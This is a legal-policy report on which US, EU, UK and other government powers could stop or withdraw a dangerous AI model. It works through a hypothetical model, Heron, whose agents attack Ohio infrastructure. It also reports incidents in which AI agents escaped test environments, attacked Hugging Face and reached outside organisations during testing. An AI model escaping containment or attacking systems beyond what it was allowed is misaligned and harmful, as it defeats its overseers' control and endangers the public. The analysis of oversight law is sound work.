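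A legally doubtful order might still work for a while. The act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes do this within days. Heron would be off in the meantime, which might be long enough if the danger was an attack in progress.

The act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Unless Congress extends the act again, the powers to set priorities and allocate services will end then.

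### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or prohibit a wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency. An order can take effect as soon as the president signs it. LawAI considers the act one of the more promising existing laws for overseeing AI. But the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Outside armed conflict, the blocking power also covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Heron's attack on Ohio does not meet the first requirement, however much damage it does.

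The act would be more useful if a foreign intelligence service were directing the attack through an account with Marlow. The president would not need to declare a new emergency, because President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and later presidents renewed it. The most obvious order would prohibit Marlow from dealing with that customer, but everyone else could keep using Heron. A president might claim that Marlow's foreign shareholders give foreigners an interest in all its property, but by that reasoning the act would cover most large American companies.

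The act also makes an exception for "information or informational materials", including publications, films and news feeds. The president cannot use the act to regulate or prohibit their import or export, directly or indirectly, whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Legion LegalTech made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June 2026, but dropped its case before the judge ruled.

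Heron's answers are mostly text, so they resemble the informational materials that the exception protects. The government would have at least two replies. First, the exception does not cover material subject to certain other export controls, which might include some code for cyberattacks. Second, the Treasury's sanctions regulations exclude information that did not exist in finished form when the parties made their deal. A customer who pays for access to Heron is buying answers that Heron has not yet produced, so the Treasury's reading would leave most of the service unprotected. But a court need not accept that reading, which comes from the executive branch.

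Presidents have used the act on the AI industry, though not to halt a model. In 2023, President Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

### Orders against foreign technology

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, relies largely on the same emergency act. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit deals involving information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. China and Russia are on the department's list of adversaries.

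The department's first ban on a company's products under this order took effect gradually. In June 2024 it prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. New sales had to stop after a month and updates after a little over three months, but people who already had the software could legally keep using it. The department has since applied the order to a form of AI, with a 2025 rule against automated driving software linked to China or Russia.

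If a Chinese company had made Heron and an American cloud company hosted it in Oregon, the department could prohibit that arrangement. It would normally notify the companies first and give them a chance to respond. The order gives the department no power over Marlow, an American company with an American model.

### Closing communications in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which commentators have sometimes called an internet kill switch, allows the president to close communications facilities. The president can close a radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, but can close a facility for wire communication, a term broad enough to include cable, only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A disaster in Ohio would therefore not allow the president to close the fibre-optic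 links to Marlow's data centre.

A president might meet the war condition more easily than this suggests. In April 2026 a federal appeals court said the country was in "an active military conflict", and section 706 does not explicitly require the facility to have any connection to the war. Marlow could reply that its data centre is a building full of computers, not a facility for wire communication. If Heron was running nowhere else, closing the cables would end the attack on Ohio, but the model could keep running inside the building.

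LawAI considers the radio provision one of the less promising powers for overseeing AI. The wire provision covers a more suitable target, but the conditions for invoking it are harder to meet. No president has used either against an AI model.

### Cybersecurity directives

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can act within hours. In December 2020, after hackers compromised a network-management program made by SolarWinds, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products immediately. It could presumably do the same with an AI agent that threatened government systems.

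CISA's directives bind civilian federal agencies. They do not cover the Pentagon's or the intelligence agencies' own systems, or bind private companies such as Marlow. CISA could have Heron removed from every civilian department by tomorrow, but that would not stop the attack on Ohio.

Some regulators can give similar orders to private companies in the industries they oversee. The Transportation Security Administration issued emergency cybersecurity directives to pipeline operators after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The agency might tell a pipeline company to disconnect an agent built on Heron, which would protect the pipeline, but it does not regulate Heron's developer.

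### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Hegseth and Amodei led to a much broader attempt to end government use of a company's models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

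The Pentagon could have wound down its contracts in the ordinary way, but it instead invoked the rarely used Supply Chain Security Act, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out. In his 3 March determination, which concerned procurement, Hegseth found that buying AI from Anthropic presented a risk, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

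When the government stops using a model, it is acting as a customer, and the model keeps running. If every federal agency stopped using Heron, Marlow would lose some revenue but continue serving everyone else from the same servers. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public three months after the designation. The Pentagon objected to limits on what Claude would do for the military and was not trying to protect the public from it.

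The ban on contractors was potentially more serious. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the Pentagon, and all three offer Anthropic's models through their clouds. If the ban had forced them to end all business with Anthropic, the company might have lost much of the computing power it needs to run Claude. The government could then have come close to shutting down a model through Anthropic's suppliers, without having to show the model was dangerous.

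Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, with different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That summer she found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

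In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act while it considered the challenge. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

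Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the act or the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Judge Lin's decision concerned a parallel designation on a different legal basis. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

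The April decision is more relevant to a future shutdown order. A court that gives heavy weight to national security may leave an order in force for months before deciding whether it is lawful. But Anthropic could keep selling Claude to the public while it waited. A company whose main product was shut off could show much greater harm, so it would have a better chance of persuading judges to suspend the order.

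### Temporary restraining orders and injunctions

A federal court can order a private company to stop an activity immediately by issuing a temporary restraining order. It can do this the same day someone asks for the order and, if the danger is urgent enough, without first hearing from the company. An order issued that way lasts up to 14 days, and the court can extend it. To keep the restriction in place until trial, the plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the company and usually a hearing.

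To get such an order, a plaintiff needs more than evidence of danger. They must have a legal claim that is likely to succeed and must face harm that money could not repair later. An Ohio water utility could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows some victims of hacking to seek an injunction. It would probably have to show that Marlow accessed its computers intentionally, which would be hard if the agents were acting against Marlow's instructions. A negligence claim under state law might fit the facts better.

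Cost is another obstacle for a private plaintiff, because federal courts normally require the plaintiff to provide security for the other side's losses in case the order proves wrong. If a model earns millions of dollars a day, full security could be far more than a town's water board could afford, although the judge can set a lower amount. The federal government does not have to provide security, but it also needs a legal claim.

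If the utility succeeded, the order would bind Marlow and anyone acting with it who knew about the order, which might include the company that hosts its servers. A judge could punish disobedience as contempt, with fines that grow every day. The judge could also tailor the order to the danger, for instance by barring Heron's agents from the internet while leaving the hospital's licensed copy alone. The officials who wrote the June 2026 export order did not have to hear argument about a narrower alternative.

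### Deleting models as a remedy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models built with its customers' pictures. The FTC had accused the company of misleading customers about how it used facial recognition and whether it deleted their photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy models built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

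The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to a shutdown. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system flagged innocent customers. The company agreed not to use the technology for security or surveillance in its stores for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

Deletion makes sense where a company obtained its training data improperly, because the company could otherwise keep the benefit of breaking the law. It fits Heron poorly if the data was lawful and the problem is what the model does. The FTC could argue that running unsafe agents is an unfair practice because it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Even then, halting the agents would deal with the danger without destroying evidence about why they attacked, as deleting the weights would.

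These cases also ended in settlements, so they do not show that the FTC could impose deletion on a developer that fought back. They were slow, too. Rite Aid stopped using its system in 2020, three years before the settlement. In an emergency the FTC can ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, but it has to persuade a judge to grant one.

The FTC began investigating leading AI developers in 2026. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena only requires a company to provide information, but the investigation could lead to a lawsuit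 or settlement that halts a model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has gone further and asked a court to change how a developer tests its models. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53 provides no injunction against a model, so Bonta relied on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares.

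The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the state's investigation.

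According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the higher number is right, it helps Bonta by supporting the claim that OpenAI misled the public and by making the attack look less like an isolated accident that the company has already dealt with.

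Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, meaning remove the danger to the public. The state also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement.

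The orders to stop could have more effect than the penalties. A judge might prohibit OpenAI from running experimental agents until it had properly isolated them from the internet. That would restrict a model on the company's own servers before any customer had used it. The June export order did not restrict Anthropic in that way. The state is not asking OpenAI to shut down a model permanently, and an order might not affect the company's public products.

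OpenAI can respond that it has already fixed the problem. In August it announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. A court has less reason to prohibit conduct that is unlikely to happen again. OpenAI may also argue that public nuisance is the wrong law for software testing. But California courts have applied that law broadly, including to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes.

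The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019. Bonta moved much faster, but his suit still came about four months after the attack, which lasted two and a half days. A court could act more quickly on a request for a temporary restraining order, but the remedies Xinhua lists do not include one.

### A governor's emergency powers

State governors can use emergency powers without a lawsuit. Under California's Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when there is extreme peril to people or property, and the act lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. The governor may then exercise all of the state's police power, meaning its general authority to protect health and safety. Governor Newsom used the act during the coronavirus pandemic, and in 2021 a state appeals court upheld his authority to make emergency orders that changed state law.

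If Marlow were based in California, the governor could try to order it to stop Heron the same day, but nobody has tested this use of the act. One reason for caution is that Colgan and colleagues concluded that state officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. Another is that in November 2026 Newsom proposed giving California a specific power to shut down rogue AI agents in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). He would need this power less if he were confident that he could already shut them down.

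### Stopping Heron by tomorrow

A temporary restraining order has the best chance of stopping Heron within a day and surviving a legal challenge. To get one, the victim or a state attorney general would need evidence linking Marlow to the attack, a suitable claim and a judge willing to act overnight. A directive under the Defense Production Act or an emergency order from a governor could be faster, since neither needs a judge's approval first, but both would rest on untested readings of the law. Officials might still choose one and rely on Marlow to obey before challenging the order in court.

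| Power | Trigger | Addressee | Speed | Review | Fit with a purely domestic danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | National defence, including some domestic emergencies | Private companies | Hours | Company can sue afterwards | Possible but untested; expires 11 December 2026 unless extended |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a threat mainly or substantially from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Hours | Company can sue afterwards; informational materials exempt | None |
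| Executive Order 13873 | Technology linked to a foreign adversary | Parties to the deal | Usually months | Companies can respond first, then sue | None for an American model |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war for cable; wider emergencies for radio | Communications facilities | Hours after a proclamation | Company can sue afterwards | Very poor |
| CISA emergency directive | Threat to government systems | Civilian federal agencies | Hours | Mostly within government | Ends some government use only |
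| Supply-chain designation | National-security risk in procurement | Agencies and their suppliers | Days or weeks | Federal courts | Ends government use; may disrupt suppliers |
| Temporary restraining order | Likely legal claim and irreparable harm | The company and those acting with it | A day or less if urgent | Judge decides first | Best, if someone has a claim |
| FTC order | Unfair or deceptive practice | The company | Months or years, unless a court grants temporary relief | FTC process and federal courts | Weak in an emergency |
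| State suit for nuisance or unfair competition | Danger to the public or an unlawful practice | The company | Months or years, unless a court grants temporary relief | Judge decides first | Good for unsafe testing, usually slow |
| California governor's emergency order | Extreme peril within the state | People and companies in the state | Hours | Company can sue afterwards | Possible but untested |

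## What can the European Union order?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine a company that refuses. It gained these powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, but by early December it was only known to have requested information. A withdrawal would apply only to the European market. Procedural rules from July 2026 add an emergency procedure, though a company could challenge the legal basis for that procedure. The examples of European regulators interrupting an AI service come from Italy, which used data-protection law against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025.

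### Which models the Commission supervises

The AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks.

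Marlow would have these duties if Heron were large enough, because it sells Heron to European customers. It would answer to the AI Office, a department of the Commission, not to any member state's government. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### From a question to a withdrawal

Articles 90 to 93 of the Act contain a series of powers, which the Commission would normally use in roughly this order.

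1. *Alert.* Under Article 90, a panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The office does not have to wait for a warning.

2. *Information request.* Article 91 lets the Commission demand the provider's safety documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission sets the deadline, and it can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer.

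3. *Evaluation.* If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Commission may demand the same access that the company's own employees have, including to the weights. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

4. *Structured dialogue.* The AI Office may hold formal talks with the company before any of these demands. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter there.

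5. *Measures.* Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request, so the word "request" is misleading. A request to withdraw a model is in practice an order to shut it down in one market.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would allow the Commission to take Heron off the market without an evaluation, but would require one before the Commission could demand a better filter. A court might not accept this reading, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced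 on Springlex, also describes withdrawal as a way to enforce a provider's obligations, which suggests that the Commission would have to identify an obligation that Marlow had broken.

The Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply of an AI system, and recall as getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Neither definition mentions models, so the Commission would have to apply them to models by analogy. If the Commission ordered Heron's withdrawal, Marlow would have to stop running it for European customers. A recall might also require Marlow to disable the hospital's licensed copy if the hospital was in Europe. Marlow could probably keep serving customers in Brazil from its computers in Ireland, because those customers are outside the European market.

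### Emergency measures

Article 93 contains no emergency procedure, but two other rules would let the Commission act faster. One is an exception to the company's right to be heard. The AI Act takes this right from an EU regulation on product safety checks, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can restrict the product first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible.

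The other is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's procedural rules of 20 July. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has made a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the company appears to have broken the Act. The rules set no minimum notice and no limit on how long the measures last. On paper, the Commission could therefore order Marlow to withdraw Heron from Europe within a day.

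This power is open to challenge because the Commission wrote it into its own procedural rules. The European Parliament and the member states, which passed the AI Act, authorised the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that could lead to fines. Marlow could argue that a power to ban a product goes beyond that. The same legislators put the Commission's interim powers over online platforms in the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it withdraw a model, so the new rules only set out how to do so quickly.

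Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to base a fine on the underlying infringement or also make a request under Article 93. The Commission also could not use the interim power if Heron turned out to be dangerous even though Marlow had followed every rule.

### How long the ordinary route could take

The Act sets no deadline for finishing a case. If the Commission hurried, it might get a model withdrawn in two or three months. Marlow would need a few weeks to answer questions, the AI Office would need several more to test the model, and Marlow would then have its ten working days to respond. The Commission could save time by skipping the tests, but it might then have too little evidence to defend its decision in court.

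A fine would take longer. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls the Digital Services Act the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against the social network X, within months of the rules taking effect. It imposed its first fine on X in December 2025, two years after opening the case. The AI Office may be slower still, since Christoph judges it badly understaffed. Only 40 of its 140 employees were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

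The office also prefers to begin with informal talks with companies about compliance. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that the office might restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

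### What happens if a company refuses

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose far more by leaving that market for a year than by paying the maximum fine once. The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept supplying the model. The articles on general-purpose models do not mention blocking a website or seizing equipment.

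A company could also ask the EU's courts to annul an order. Suing would not automatically suspend the order, so Heron would stay off the European market unless a judge granted interim relief.

### The code of practice

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help providers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta declined to sign.

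Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to define in advance which levels of systemic risk they would accept, and to go ahead with developing, supplying or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must fix the problem before proceeding. This includes, where necessary, holding back the model, restricting its supply, withdrawing it or recalling it.

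This promise plainly covers a model already in use, a question the Seoul commitments left open. If Marlow signed the code and later found Heron's risks unacceptable, it could not keep supplying Heron while it looked for a solution. The promise also covers development and internal use, which are outside Article 93's power to withdraw a model.

As in Seoul, however, the company chooses the limits and decides whether a model has crossed them. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, but it does not require a shutdown switch or set a deadline for stopping the model.

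Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but a signatory that ignored it would lose its easiest way to show that it had met its duties under the Act. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Anthropic's own promises to delay now depend partly on competitors, but as a signatory it still has to explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

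### National authorities and the stop button

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as the bank's purchasing agent. National authorities supervise most of these systems. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban the system from its own country's market and must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, the other member states must restrict the system too.

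These powers stop a product but not the model it runs on. If Spain banned the bank's agent, Marlow could still supply Heron to every other Spanish customer. The AI Office, not a national authority, supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so it would supervise a chatbot that Marlow built on Heron.

Article 14, the Act's best-known provision on stopping AI, also concerns systems. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, to let people oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. An employer using a recruitment program built on Heron could stop the program this way, but not Heron itself.

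This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The delay also limits national authorities, which cannot enforce requirements before they take effect. The authorities can still act against practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as harmful manipulation.

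### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began by sending information requests about safety, security and model training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked AI companies, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

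Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Opening an investigation would start the process that can lead to a fine, but it would not restrict any model.

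### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Both incidents happened during testing, which the Act largely exempts. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The preamble, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), also excludes models used before that point solely for research, development and prototyping, but adds that a company must comply once it markets the model.

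Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, the official said, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

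Scannell has the better reading of the exemption. Whether it applies depends on whether the company has marketed the model, which means supplying it commercially, and a company does not supply an agent commercially when it escapes. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for changing the law, but it gives little support for a different reading of the current text.

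The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The argument is strongest if the company later sold the model that escaped, or was still developing a model already on the market, and weakest for an experimental model that was never released. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission may use this argument, since Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

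Even if the Commission wins, it could not withdraw a model that nobody outside the company uses. It would have to request safeguards instead, and might argue that these include suspending a dangerous test until the company has isolated it properly. Nobody has tested whether Article 93 allows this. If the Commission loses, the EU will have no power under the Act over the kind of incident that prompted its first investigations.

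### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, interrupted ChatGPT three years before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. It used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

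The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their information and had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. None of these complaints concerned dangerous uses of the model. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would respond and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

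OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy within about a day. ChatGPT kept running everywhere else, and people in Italy could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI did not have to delete any weights, even though the Garante doubted that the training had been lawful. The block was much narrower than Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026, partly because OpenAI had to sort its users by location rather than nationality.

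On 11 April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI would have to make before the service could resume, including clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and a check on users' ages. OpenAI made enough of them for the service to return on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged.

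The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time. OpenAI has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, so the Irish authority would now normally lead. Article 66 of the GDPR would still let another country's regulator take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante used the same legal power against less cooperative companies in January 2025. On 28 January it asked two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, whether they used it for training and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer. On 29 January the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

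The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly unsatisfactory, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It also opened an investigation.

The order had less effect than the one against OpenAI. The app had already gone from app stores, but people who had installed it could keep it, and DeepSeek's website remained accessible from Italy. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so other companies could run copies that the order did not cover.

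No quick settlement followed, and in June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case because DeepSeek did not adequately warn users that its answers might be false. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, including in Italian. Those warnings would have had little purpose if the Garante's order had ended the service in Italy.

The different results had more to do with the companies than with the law. OpenAI had paying subscribers in Italy and wanted to expand in Europe, so it had good reason to obey and negotiate. DeepSeek offered its free chatbot from China and had little in Europe that a regulator could seize. The Commission would have the same difficulty enforcing a withdrawal order against a provider that did not mind losing the European market.

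## What can the United Kingdom, China and South Korea order?

A British minister who wanted to stop an AI model today would probably have to make emergency regulations under a 2004 law, a power ministers did not use even during the coronavirus pandemic. A bill before Parliament would let ministers require essential services to stop using a model, but it had not become law by the end of November 2026. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service offered to the public, and have done so on a small scale. South Korea's AI law lets a minister order a company to stop breaking certain rules, and a company that refuses can be fined up to about $20,000. DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea in 2025 by agreement rather than under an order.

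### Britain's emergency regulations

Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom. Disruption to supplies of water, energy or money can count. If agents running on Heron were attacking British water companies, ministers could easily show that the attacks met this definition, even though the act does not mention AI.

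Section 21 sets three conditions for emergency regulations. An emergency must be happening or about to happen, the regulations must be necessary to deal with it, and the need must be urgent. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if going through the King would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must declare that they are proportionate and compatible with the Convention rights that the Human Rights Act protects.

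Within those limits, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning an activity or confiscating property. A minister could therefore order a data centre in Slough to cut off servers running Heron, and anyone who refused could go to prison for up to three months. A court could strike down the regulations, and they would lapse after 30 days at most, or sooner if Parliament did not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

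But Marlow's own servers are in Virginia and Ireland, where British regulations could not make anyone turn them off. Ministers could only tell British customers to stop using Heron or tell network operators to block it.

Under the necessity condition, ministers can also duplicate an existing power only if relying on it would risk serious delay or might not work well enough. If Parliament created an ordinary power to shut down AI models, ministers would have to explain why they were not using that instead.

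Other British laws give the government less power to shut down a model. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can direct the regulator Ofcom to suspend a communications network or service to protect public safety or national security, which might cut the connection to a model without stopping the model itself. Export controls could also cover AI, but NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide from an English industry group, points out that they would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology.

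Data-protection law has come closest to halting an AI product in Britain. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office warned Snap, the company behind Snapchat, that it might have to stop processing data for its chatbot My AI. The regulator closed the case the following year without ordering Snap to stop.

### The cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers a more practical power. It would update the rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, four days after the US order against Anthropic.

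Clause 43 would let a minister give directions to a regulated organisation if a compromise of its network, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. The minister leading the debate told MPs that a direction could require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model" (Hansard, 2026).

That is an order to a user of the model. If Heron had broken into a water company's control systems, the government could make the company disconnect Heron, and Marlow could keep serving everyone else. A regulated data centre might have to isolate a copy of Heron that threatened its network. Clause 43 would not apply if terrorists were using Heron to design a pathogen but no organisation's network was at risk.

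In August the government proposed a second kind of direction, aimed at risky suppliers. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a minister could ban a provider of essential services from using another company's products, or make it remove or disable them, if using them in its network could create a national-security risk. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary and its requirements proportionate, but nobody would have to show that an attack had happened or was imminent.

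The direction would have to allow a reasonable time for any action it required, such as removing software, but a ban on using Heron could apply at once. The minister could direct only organisations that regulations had already specified, and both Houses of Parliament would normally have to approve those regulations first, which could cause a delay. In urgent cases the minister could go without that approval for up to 28 days.

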